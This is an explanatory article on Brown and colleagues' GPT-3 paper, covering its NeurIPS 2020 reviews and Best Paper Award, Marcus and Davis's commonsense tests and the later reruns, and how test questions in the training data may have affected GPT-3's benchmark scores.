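# Critics of Tom Brown's GPT-3 paper and its NeurIPS 2020 Best Paper Award

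## What the GPT-3 paper claimed, and how NeurIPS judged it

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) is a machine-learning paper by Tom B. Brown, Benjamin Mann and 29 colleagues at OpenAI, an American AI company. It introduced GPT-3, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI released the paper in May 2020, and in December it won one of three Best Paper Awards at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's leading meetings.

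NeurIPS reviewers questioned how much science the GPT-3 paper contained and whether anyone else could reproduce the work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, tested GPT-3 on everyday situations and collected its mistakes. Another dispute concerns test questions that appeared in the training data. "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about large language models in general, questioned whether such models deal with meaning at all and whether the benefits of their size outweigh the drawbacks.

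Brown's name comes first on the paper, but a footnote marks him, Mann, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah as equal contributors. According to the paper's contribution notes, Brown helped build the large models and the software that trained them, ran the training experiments with three others, and helped write the paper. Dario Amodei "designed and led the research". Brown later co-founded Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI.

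### Doing a task from the prompt

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Its size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2, and 17 billion for the largest earlier model of the same general kind. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), most of them from web pages and the rest from books and English Wikipedia.

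In 2020, researchers normally made such a model useful by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of one particular task, usually thousands of them. Brown and colleagues objected that every task requires a new set of examples, and that a large model can pick up accidental patterns in a narrow set, so that a high score exaggerates how well it does the task. They also noted that people mostly manage with an instruction or a couple of examples. They therefore left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and put the task into the prompt, the text that the model receives and continues.

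One of the GPT-3 paper's arithmetic prompts is "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A:". GPT-3 continues the text, and its answer counts as correct only if the continuation is exactly 124. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt includes no solved examples and at most an instruction. In the one-shot setting, it includes one solved example before the question. In the few-shot setting, it includes as many as fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters don't change in any of these settings, so it retains nothing from the prompt once the prompt is removed.

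"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" left open whether this deserves the name "learning". GPT-3 might work out a new task from the examples, or the examples might only help it recognise a task it had already met in training. The paper's best evidence for the first possibility comes from artificial puzzles. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word after the researchers had put a stray punctuation mark or space between each pair of letters. It succeeded 8% of the time with no example, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Strings like that are rare on the web, so GPT-3 probably did work out the puzzle from the examples, although the researchers could not rule out that similar puzzles had been in the training data. But a handful of sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French, and the researchers accepted that GPT-3 must have learned the language in training.

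### The claim and the results

The central claim is about scaling, which means making a model larger and training it with more data and computation while hardly changing the method. Earlier research had found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. Brown and colleagues guessed that the ability to do tasks from a prompt would grow too. To test this, they trained eight models, from 125 million parameters up to GPT-3 itself, on the same number of tokens and gave them all the same tests. Average scores across 42 benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) rose with size, and few-shot scores rose faster than zero-shot ones. The argument depends on this pattern across sizes, and Brown and colleagues warned against treating the average itself as a rigorous measure.

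With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit additions and only 9 to 10% of five-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of the two-digit sums right and almost nothing harder, so accuracy jumped at the largest size rather than rising gradually. To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and his colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test and found 17. They also found mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which look more like errors in calculation than in recall. The 17 matches are far too few to explain a score of 80%, though the search covered only two ways of writing a sum and would have missed, for instance, a table of figures.

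The few-shot results on established benchmarks were very uneven. The comparison column shows the best other system that Brown and colleagues listed, usually a fine-tuned one.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language tasks, averaged | 71.8% | 89.0% |
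| ARC (Challenge) | Answer hard school science questions | 51.5% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | Answer detailed factual questions | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| WiC | Decide if a word has the same sense in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1% |

WiC is a yes-or-no test, so GPT-3's score of 49.4% was no better than chance. Brown and his colleagues tried several wordings of the prompt, and none helped. GPT-3 was also weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and they suspected that comparing two pieces of text was generally difficult for a model that processes text only from left to right.

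The most widely repeated result was probably the one about fake news articles. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from a news site, had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each, and asked about 80 people in the United States to tell the machine's articles from the real ones. The participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For articles from a deliberately bad model the figure was 86%, so they were paying attention. A second experiment with articles of around 500 words also came out at 52%. In both experiments, casual readers judged whether a text sounded human, not whether it was true, and the researchers noted that GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines.

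### The summer of 2020

In July OpenAI began to let selected outsiders use GPT-3, and examples of its output spread quickly on social media. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* quoted one developer who wrote that playing with it "feels like seeing the future". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hype "way too much" and said the model "sometimes makes very silly mistakes". Synced (2020) reported on a recipe creator and a comedy-sketch writer built on GPT-3, and also on an attack by Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, on a tweet generator that used it. Nine philosophers contributed to Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues' *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)* on the website Daily Nous, and they disagreed too. David Chalmers saw "hints of general intelligence" and a possible mindless path to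 more of it. Shannon Vallor thought understanding was out of reach for GPT-3 and any bigger version, because understanding is a labour kept up over a lifetime and the model starts from nothing each time. Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, thought the model was far below human level on most tasks, but that interesting things happened when one scaled these models up.

### The reviews

NeurIPS (2020) published four anonymous reviews of the paper. The version it printed is much shorter than the one OpenAI had released in May. To fit the page limit, Brown and colleagues cut the arithmetic and news-article experiments from the main text but kept GPT-3's failure on the WiC benchmark.

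Reviewer 1 called the paper "seminal", promised to fight for an oral presentation, and recommended it for the best paper award. The reviewer was impressed that a very large network could do language tasks without fine-tuning, which seemed new and "unforeseen", and that the team had trained a series of smaller models to see where the ability came from. Reviewer 2 was also positive, but pointed out that prompting was not a new method, since GPT-2 had already worked that way. Reviewer 2 also noted that very few examples fit into 2,048 tokens if each is an entire article.

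Reviewer 3 thought these models might reach a surprising level of reasoning just by "crunching data", or they might not, in which case the tests are too easy and the field needs better ones. The reviewer did not choose between these possibilities, and expected the paper to set off a wave of new work either way. Reviewer 3 also called the work "virtually irreproducible by all but a few major players", meaning industrial laboratories with large resources. The paper's own figures support this. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, or roughly ten years' work for a machine that performs a quadrillion operations a second. Yet the other three reviewers all answered "Yes" to the form's question about reproducibility, and Reviewer 1 praised the paper for supplying every necessary detail. The reviewers seem to have had different things in mind, since a laboratory with enough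 computers could follow the paper's method, but hardly any university could afford to.

The sharpest criticism came from Reviewer 4, who found "a lack of scientific contributions and insights". The reviewer thought it "not that surprising" that more data, parameters and computation had produced better scores, and considered it unfair to compare GPT-3 with much smaller models. The reviewer wanted to know why the scores improved, which linguistic abilities a larger model gains, and whether better prediction also brings numerical reasoning, causal inference or coherence over a long text. Another question was whether a model a thousand times bigger would keep improving at the same rate. Reviewer 4 was also uneasy that the press had treated GPT-3 as close to general intelligence, and asked for more about practical limitations and a more modest tone. Reviewer 2, by contrast, admired the paper for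 avoiding "strong wording". Reviewer 4 still thought the paper worth accepting for its engineering and the range of its experiments.

Brown and his co-authors replied in a response that NeurIPS published with the reviews. Reviewer 3 had asked them to move more of the ethical discussion into the main text. They agreed that this would have been better but said they lacked space. When asked about still larger models, they answered that the trend had held across eight orders of magnitude, and that they expected a plateau at some point but did not know where. They wrote that fine-tuning, causal and numerical reasoning, long-term coherence and the other topics the reviewers had raised could each fill a paper, so they left them for later.

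The response is polite but thin. The trend it cites is in prediction error, but Reviewer 4 had asked about few-shot scores, and the jump in arithmetic performance shows that a particular skill need not follow the smooth curve. The response also does not address reproducibility or a data-filtering bug that Reviewers 1 and 3 had both mentioned.

A senior reviewer then weighed all this in a meta-review, which NeurIPS also published. The meta-reviewer noted that GPT-3 was behind the best existing systems on most tasks, but that it was new for one model to do so well on so many of them with few or no examples. The meta-reviewer sided with Reviewer 3 on reproducibility and mostly agreed with Reviewer 4 that the "scientific insights are limited, and the contribution is largely engineering", but still recommended accepting the paper for its experimental findings and thorough analysis.

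### The award

The GPT-3 paper was one of 1,898 accepted from 9,467 submissions, by NeurIPS's own count (2020). A committee of five researchers chose the award winners separately. According to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2020 award recipients* (NeurIPS, 2020), the committee started with the 30 submissions that had the highest review scores. Two members read each one, along with its reviews and author response, and the committee narrowed the field to nine. All five members then read and ranked the nine and met online to choose three winners. The GPT-3 paper must therefore have been among the 30 submissions with the highest scores, regardless of Reviewer 4's opinion of its insights.

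The committee worked from a list of criteria. It considered whether a paper could endure, whether it offered new and, if possible, deep insights, and whether it was creative and unexpected and might change how people think. It also considered whether the paper was rigorous and elegant without over-claiming, whether it was scientific and reproducible, and whether it described its broader impact accurately.

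The other two winners were theoretical. One solved a long-standing open problem about how players in a game can reach a certain kind of equilibrium, and the other proved new bounds for approximating large matrices. The committee praised the GPT-3 paper for showing that a large enough language model could do so well on so many problems without additional training, which it called "a very surprising result" likely to have a substantial and lasting impact. It also praised the paper's "very extensive and thoughtful" discussion of broader impact, which covers misuse, bias and energy use, and suggested that other authors might follow its example.

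These reasons closely match the questions about endurance, surprise and broader impact. They do not address the complaint about engineering or reproducibility, the item on the committee's own list where the paper was weakest. The committee had the reviews, so it presumably knew of both objections and thought other things mattered more.

That largely explains how one paper could earn both verdicts. The meta-reviewer and the committee agreed about what Brown and his colleagues had found. The meta-reviewer asked how much the finding explained. The paper shows that few-shot performance improves with scale but offers little explanation of why. The committee gave more weight to how unexpected the finding was and what it might lead to, and a result can rate highly on both without an explanation.

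The two sides did disagree about how surprising the improvement was. Reviewer 4 called it unsurprising, and the committee called it very surprising. Reviewer 4's view had some support, since two of the paper's authors, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had predicted that a giant model would go on improving. But they had predicted lower error, not that a model without fine-tuning would beat specialised systems at trivia. Researchers in 2020 also disagreed about whether scaling up would keep working. Brown and colleagues quote others who saw small gains from doubling a model's size on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply a passage's last word, and concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the best score on that test by 18 points. The committee had the stronger case on surprise, but Reviewer 4's question about why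 the approach worked remained unanswered.

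## Marcus and Davis: commonsense tests of GPT-3

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 in August 2020, about four months before the paper won its award. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), an article for MIT Technology Review, they accepted that GPT-3 wrote grammatical and even idiomatic English, but argued that its grasp of the world was often so far off that nobody could trust what it wrote. They explained that a system like GPT-3 learns from text how people use words in relation to other words, and then does "something like a massive act of cutting and pasting". If so, fluency is poor evidence of understanding, because fluency is what training on text produces.

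Marcus and Davis called the GPT-3 paper "fairly reserved" about whether the model was a step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can reason roughly as broadly as a person, but they attacked the paper's central idea. By their count, GPT-3 had a hundred times more training data than GPT-2, and they thought this had helped "only a bit". Marcus had published a list of GPT-2's mistakes earlier that year, and GPT-3 still made the same kinds of mistakes.

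### The grape juice prompt

In their best-known prompt, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay. You sniff it, but you have a bad cold and can't smell anything. You are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

Grape juice is harmless, and Marcus and Davis pointed out that shops sell a cranberry-grape drink. A person would ask whether the mixture was dangerous, but they thought GPT-3 had produced the sentence because similar sentences often follow phrases such as "you can't smell anything" and "so you drink it".

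*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), the full list of prompts and continuations published alongside the article, contains better evidence for this explanation. It includes the same story with other ingredients. When the teaspoon held bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital, and Marcus and Davis scored all three answers as successes. Yet the continuation for grape juice was the deadliest of the four. GPT-3 was probably following the pattern of the story, with the ingredient making little difference. In that case, the three successes don't show much knowledge of poisons either.

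GPT-3's answer can be read more charitably. OpenAI trained it to predict how a text continues, not to judge whether a drink is safe, and a storyteller who mentions that someone has a bad cold and can't smell a drink is usually preparing the reader for something nasty.

Marcus and Davis expected a defence of this sort and tried rewording the prompt. They told GPT-3 that some of the actions in the following questions had serious consequences while others were fine, and asked it to identify which mixtures were dangerous. They then repeated the story and asked it to choose whether the mixture was dangerous or safe, and GPT-3 chose safe.

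Marcus and Davis wrote that an optimist would conclude that GPT-3 had the necessary knowledge all along and that the first wording had merely confused it. They disagreed for two reasons. First, users have "no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work, and someone who doesn't already know that grape juice is safe can't tell when to stop rewording. Second, they argued that language could hardly have confused GPT-3, since its command of syntax was perfect, and that it instead lacked any understanding of how the words relate to the world.

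One correct choice between two options is weak evidence that a model has common sense, because guessing would be right half the time. But failing on one wording doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, as research on people suggests. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and language models answered short problems about everyday causes, where changing a single word changed the right answer. Both groups did well on a version in which soup gets warmer, but badly when the soup was on the table and therefore got colder. People who missed a question once were much more likely to miss it the second time, so they were not just guessing or being careless. Presumably they all knew that soup cools on a table. Failed prompts are therefore not enough to support the claim that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world. That claim depends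 on Marcus and Davis's account of how the model learns, which is related to the argument that text alone cannot yield meaning.

### What 157 tests can show

OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis research access to GPT-3. Marcus recalled in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that Greg Brockman, the company's chief technology officer, had promised them priority in 2020 but never followed up. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague with access, ran the prompts for them.

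He ran nearly all of them twice, once with GPT-3 set to return its most probable continuation and once with some randomness allowed. The 157 tests therefore cover only about 80 different prompts. Marcus and Davis graded the answers and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed" answers, which were nearly right or barely possible.

Marcus and Davis had written the prompts to be hard for the language technology of the day. They had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game handled reasonably, without recording how many. They disclosed this, called the totals "essentially meaningless" and asked other researchers not to use the list as a benchmark.

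The missing prompts could greatly change the failure rate. If Marcus and Davis had dropped 80 prompts that GPT-3 would have passed at both settings, including them would have lowered the rate from 45% to about 22%. If they had dropped several hundred such prompts, it would have been lower still. Readers therefore can't use the sample to estimate how often GPT-3 failed at common sense, even for questions of this type. But a few clear cases are enough to show that GPT-3 sometimes failed badly at questions any adult could answer, and they are nearly enough to support the article's main conclusion that people shouldn't rely on GPT-3 for advice about drinks or furniture.

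Marcus and Davis printed six failures in the article and linked to the full list. For at least two of the six, GPT-3 had passed the same prompt at the other setting. In one, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. In the printed continuation, GPT-3 removes the door and cuts it in half with a table saw, but in the other run it suggested taking the table apart. In another, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. The printed continuation turns to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. In the other run, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis accepted as reasonable. These pairs support the charge that GPT-3 was unreliable, but fit less well with the idea that it could not do such problems.

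### Two reruns in 2022

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried the article's six prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported in *My Bet* (2022) that it got four right. In two of the correct answers, the drinker now took a sip to find out whether grape juice spoiled the taste, and the table went through the doorway without its legs. Alexander gave half a mark for a prompt about a lawyer whose suit is stained and who owns a stylish bathing suit. In GPT-3's answer the lawyer still wore the bathing suit to court, but the text added that this was not normal court attire. The sixth answer got no marks, making the score 4.5 out of 6. Alexander also reran nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and counted between five and seven successes.

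Alexander blamed some of the remaining errors on the questions. GPT-3 completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", where Marcus would have wanted "English". But Americans don't normally say in English that they are fluent in English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess. When Alexander asked outright for the likely first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered English.

Alexander saw a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus finds simple tasks it can't do and argues that they require real intelligence, and a bigger model then does them within a year or two. He wrote that Marcus might still be right that people have some kind of intelligence that such models lack, but that none of the listed failures had identified it.

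Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by rerunning nearly their whole list on an updated GPT-3. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers out of 80 prompts, a success rate of 50%, up from 45%. They agreed that the new version was much less likely to write something bizarre or drift off the subject, and that its mistakes were subtler.

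They also noted that Alexander had retested only prompts that GPT-3 had failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline. GPT-3 had got worse on some prompts. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two left and three joined, it correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. A model whose answers vary from run to run will also pass some prompts it once failed, even if it hasn't improved. Two of Alexander's four clear successes were on the table and lemonade prompts, which the 2020 model had already passed once.

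Davis and Marcus's own comparison has problems too. A difference of five percentage points on 80 prompts could easily be due to chance. They also graded more strictly the second time. In 2020 they did not penalize GPT-3 for repeating the prompt, but in 2022 a significant stylistic error was enough to rule out a success. One answer about a diner with soup and no spoon sensibly proposed asking for a spoon, and failed only because it added that a fork might do. The scoring treated this mistake the same as a proposal to saw a door in half. Together, the two reruns suggest a real but moderate improvement, larger than five points if absurd mistakes matter more than small ones.

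Marcus granted that the new model was more likely to get any given example right, but saw "zero qualitative change". He thought it still had no internal model of the world and had just been trained on more word sequences. He offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to find some failures.

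The disagreement is narrower than the tone of the exchange suggests. Alexander and Marcus both expected the next model to make fewer mistakes but still make some. Alexander saw no reason why mistakes shouldn't keep getting rarer until they hardly mattered, while Marcus thought they came from a defect that more text would not repair. A list of failures can't settle this, because if the next model avoids them, Marcus can write a new list, and Alexander can point out that doing so keeps getting harder.

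Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, asked GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months, on the grounds that a new cow takes that long to be born. Davis said he had picked these examples partly because GPT-3 failed on them. When he asked instead whether a dead cow would ever be alive again, GPT-3 answered no. The word "when" implies that the cow will come back, and GPT-3's first answer did not correct that premise.

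### GPT-4, and more than scale

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a reader of Alexander's essay gave it all 15 prompts from the essay, the nine that GPT-2 had failed and the six from the *Bloviator* article, and reported that it answered every one correctly. Others objected that the prompts were probably in GPT-4's training data, since they had been on the web for years along with long discussions of what was wrong with the answers. Nobody outside OpenAI could check, because the company did not publish the training data. One person reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which counts against simple memorisation, though the sample was small. GPT-4 was very likely better at such questions than GPT-3, but the results are little help in estimating how often it would fail on new ones.

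Alexander credits "AI size" in the full title of his essay, but OpenAI had also changed how it trained the models. It had trained the 2022 version of GPT-3 further to follow instructions, which should help when a prompt is a question written as a story. It trained GPT-4 on people's ratings of the model's answers. More recent models also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and work through a question at length before replying.

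Brown and his colleagues reported in the GPT-3 paper that the model had trouble with "common sense physics", such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. They wrote that scaling up pure prediction was likely "to hit limits", and suggested learning the training goal from people, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adding images. Like their critics, they doubted that more text would be enough. Nobody can now tell whether size alone would have fixed the grape juice prompt, because the later models that people tried it on had also received extra training.

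### Reliability at easy questions in 2026

Marcus and Alexander had much the same argument again in 2025, this time about pictures. The 2022 essay had described a bet with a reader that image generators would soon draw complicated scenes correctly, and in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) Alexander announced that the judge had ruled in his favour. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specifics but denied that anyone had solved the general problem of building a whole from its parts. He also suspected that the old prompts were in the training data. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that the model did just as well on new prompts of about the same difficulty. That August, in *GPT-5* (2025), Marcus called OpenAI's latest model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

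Marcus has since been more positive about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which does very well on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, in which it writes itself compact symbolic notes about how each game works. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and felt vindicated, having argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. This is partly fair, since he was right that such models would be useful, but in 2022 he thought large language models could not overcome their weakness without being combined with a symbolic system. He acknowledged that little is known about how Astra works, so it's unclear whether OpenAI built in anything like that or whether the model learned to write such notes in training.

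In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing". He stressed how much the mathematician had contributed, and that the work relied on software that checks every step of a proof, a kind of tool few other fields have. His complaint about everyday use had hardly changed since 2020. He wrote that current AI still isn't trustworthy enough for many applications. Earlier that month Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, had conceded that there was "an argument that things are improving", but still thought the systems followed instructions poorly.

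*Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark from Google, supplies the kind of measurement that Marcus and Davis could not make in 2020. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer. They wrote new questions instead of reusing known failures, grouped them into families of four close variants, and ran them repeatedly. The best five models got 96 to 98% right on a single try and 100% when allowed four tries. But when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions, those five averaged only 86%. The top consistency score, 92.4%, went to one of Google's competitors (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Among the weaker models, the gap between answering correctly at least once in four tries and doing so every time was as large as 80 percentage points.

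Some of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. That is still a problem for anyone who wants to give it a long series of small jobs without checking them.

This supports the optimists of 2020 fairly well. When the best models get an easy question wrong, they can nearly always get it right on another attempt. Marcus and Davis are still partly right, because a user can't tell in advance which attempt will be wrong.

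The 86% figure doesn't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had missed at least once in four tries. The best models would presumably do better on easy questions picked without this filter. The filter resembles what Marcus and Davis did with AI Dungeon, although Kelly and colleagues documented theirs and then tested many other models. The exam also has only 16 prompts on common sense and physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

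SimpleBench is a closer match for what Marcus and Davis wrote about, which is everyday situations described in words. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions on space and time, social situations and trick wording. Nine people without special knowledge averaged 83.7%. Its makers used to advertise that this average beat every model they had tested, including a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable that scored 81.9%, but they had crossed out that claim by November 2026.

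## Were the test questions in the training data?

A benchmark score should show how well a model handles questions it hasn't seen. GPT-3's training text came mostly from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and many benchmarks are on the web, sometimes with their answers. If a page of test questions gets into the training data, the model may repeat an answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination. Before GPT-3, one of the first teams to train a language model on Common Crawl had already found and removed a document that overlapped with one of its own tests.

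### The filter and the bug

Brown and colleagues tried to remove the test questions before training. Their filter searched the training data for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark, then deleted the run and about 200 characters around it. If the deletions split a document into more than ten pieces, the filter dropped the whole document. An earlier version had dropped a document after a single match, which removed entire books because a test passage quoted one line from them. A bug made the revised filter fail on long documents such as books. The team discovered this when it checked for leftover overlaps, and by then training GPT-3 again would have cost too much.

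Two of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers mentioned the bug. Reviewer 1 thought it was small and well explained, and gave the paper credit for admitting it. Reviewer 3 called it a partial leak of test data and wanted it in the main text, because only people who read the appendix would find out. This complaint applies to the shortened version, since OpenAI's longer version from May describes the bug in the main text. The bug was in the filter and was exposed by the contamination analysis, though Reviewer 1 placed it in the analysis itself. That would have been worse, because nobody could have relied on a faulty analysis to judge how much the leak affected the scores.

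### Scoring the clean questions

The team failed to remove all the overlaps, so they tried to measure their effect. They flagged every question that shared a run of words with any training document, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The run was usually 13 words long, but as short as eight for benchmarks with short questions. They then compared GPT-3's score on the unflagged questions, called the clean subset, with its score on the full benchmark. If memorised answers had helped, the clean score should be lower.

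The check flags too much by design. One match anywhere was enough, and the search covered all of the filtered Common Crawl text, although training had used only about 40% of it. On about a quarter of the benchmarks it flagged more than half the questions, yet most clean scores were close to the full ones. The paper's appendix gives figures for every benchmark, including these:

| Benchmark | Questions flagged | Full score | Flagged questions | Clean questions |
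|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 43% | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| TriviaQA | 17% | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| Winograd | 60% | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| PIQA | 29% | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| Anagrams (easier version) | 7% | 40.2 | 76.2 | 37.4 |
| DROP | 93% | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| QuAC | 99% | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 |

Many of the matches were harmless. DROP and QuAC test reading comprehension, and in every overlap the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question or its answer. LAMBADA had a lot of real contamination, but GPT-3 did less than one point better on the flagged questions. This is reassuring because LAMBADA was one of the tests where GPT-3 most clearly beat earlier systems.

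Brown and colleagues withheld results they had planned to report on five benchmarks, four based on Wikipedia and one on children's books. These tests were almost entirely in the training data, which left no usable clean subset.

Winograd tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to. The researchers also found 132 of its 273 questions in the training data, though in a different format from their prompts. The main text gives the flagged share as 45%, but the appendix table lists 164 flagged questions, or 60%. Either way, the clean subset is so small that four or five answers would account for the whole difference between the flagged and clean scores. Brown and colleagues marked the Winograd result with an asterisk.

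### The PIQA gap

PIQA asks which of two methods would achieve an everyday practical goal. The check flagged 29% of its questions, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean subset than on the full set. That sounds minor, but the full score already includes the clean questions, which dilutes the difference. The full score is an average of the flagged and clean scores, weighted by the number of questions in each group, so:

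full score − clean score = share flagged × (flagged score − clean score)

Dividing 3 by 0.29 gives a gap of about 10 points between flagged and clean questions. In the appendix table, GPT-3 scored 89.9% on 526 flagged questions and 79.3% on 1,312 clean ones, which confirms the estimate with an actual difference of 10.6 points. With that many questions, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

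Memory might explain some of GPT-3's correct answers on PIQA. GPT-3 could hardly have memorised the test set itself, because it came out after OpenAI had collected the training data and its answers were hidden. But the question writers had used web pages, some of which were in the training data. GPT-3 might have picked the right method because that method appeared on those pages.

Alternatively, questions copied from web pages may be easier. In the anagram tests, for example, many of the flagged items were palindromes such as "kayak" or other trivial cases, so GPT-3 did far better on them without having memorised anything.

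Brown and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking at a model 25 times smaller, which should be able to memorise much less. Its score fell by a similar amount on the clean questions, so they suspected that the flagged questions were easier. They admitted that they could not prove this and marked the PIQA result with an asterisk too.

Their suspicion is reasonable, but the record they reported on PIQA is still in doubt. GPT-3 scored 82.8% on the official test, against 79.4% for the best earlier system. It scored 79.3% on clean questions from a separate practice set, which would erase that lead. The earlier system might also have done worse on those questions, but the paper doesn't give that system's score on them.

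### What word matching misses

Rewording a question is enough to get it past this kind of check. For *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues had a language model rewrite test questions. In a maths problem about Janet's ducks, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day". The rest of the problem was changed in similar ways, so a search for runs of ten words shared between the two versions finds nothing.

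Yang and colleagues then trained Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, on rewritten questions. Its score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about level with the much stronger GPT-4. Its score on the maths test rose from 28.7% to 95.3%.

The MMLU experiment trained its model on the rewritten questions 16 times, and there is no evidence that OpenAI did anything similar. The experiment shows how much a word-matching check can miss, but not how much it missed in GPT-3's case. However, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports widespread reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, even though its developers had worked hard to filter them out. In controlled experiments, training on such questions raised accuracy on a reasoning benchmark by up to 22 points, while the score on a comparison benchmark stayed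 flat.

Yang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 directly on the maths test, and it got every question right. The smaller model in the PIQA comparison was about the same size, so it was large enough to memorise a test. But it had not been trained on PIQA repeatedly, and a larger model should still memorise more of a page that appears only once or twice in its training data, so the comparison is decent evidence but not decisive.

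The clean questions can also differ from the rest in difficulty. On QuAC, GPT-3 scored ten points higher on the clean questions, but there were only 38 of them. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that an easier clean subset could hide the effect of memorisation. They thought this was unlikely across so many benchmarks, and the differences looked much the same for small models. That is a good argument against a large effect from copied questions, but it is less convincing for reworded ones, which could raise both the clean and flagged scores and leave no gap between them.

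Simple recall still can't explain everything GPT-3 did. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 three-digit subtractions. They found 17 of the additions and only two of the subtractions, yet GPT-3 got 94% of the subtractions right.

### Learning a task or recognising it

Training data can also contain a kind of task without containing the particular test questions. That is partly why Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 really learns from a prompt. They thought the answer might vary by task, and using invented words seemed a good candidate for real learning. In one example, they defined "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which people "screeghed at each other for several minutes."

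To test whether models learn a task from the correct answers in a prompt, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced those answers with random ones in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. For example, a prompt might contain 16 film reviews, each randomly labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review to classify. A model that learned the task from the labels should have done very badly, but scores typically fell by only 0 to 5 points, and GPT-3 followed the same pattern. Prompts with random labels generally still worked much better than prompts with no examples. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible answers, the kind of text and the layout.

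Min and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned a new task if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, but that they had if learning also includes adjusting to the format and type of text. The result is an average, and one smaller model lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial texts. The tasks were also ordinary, such as judging sentiment, and the models had presumably already learned from the web what a favourable review looks like.

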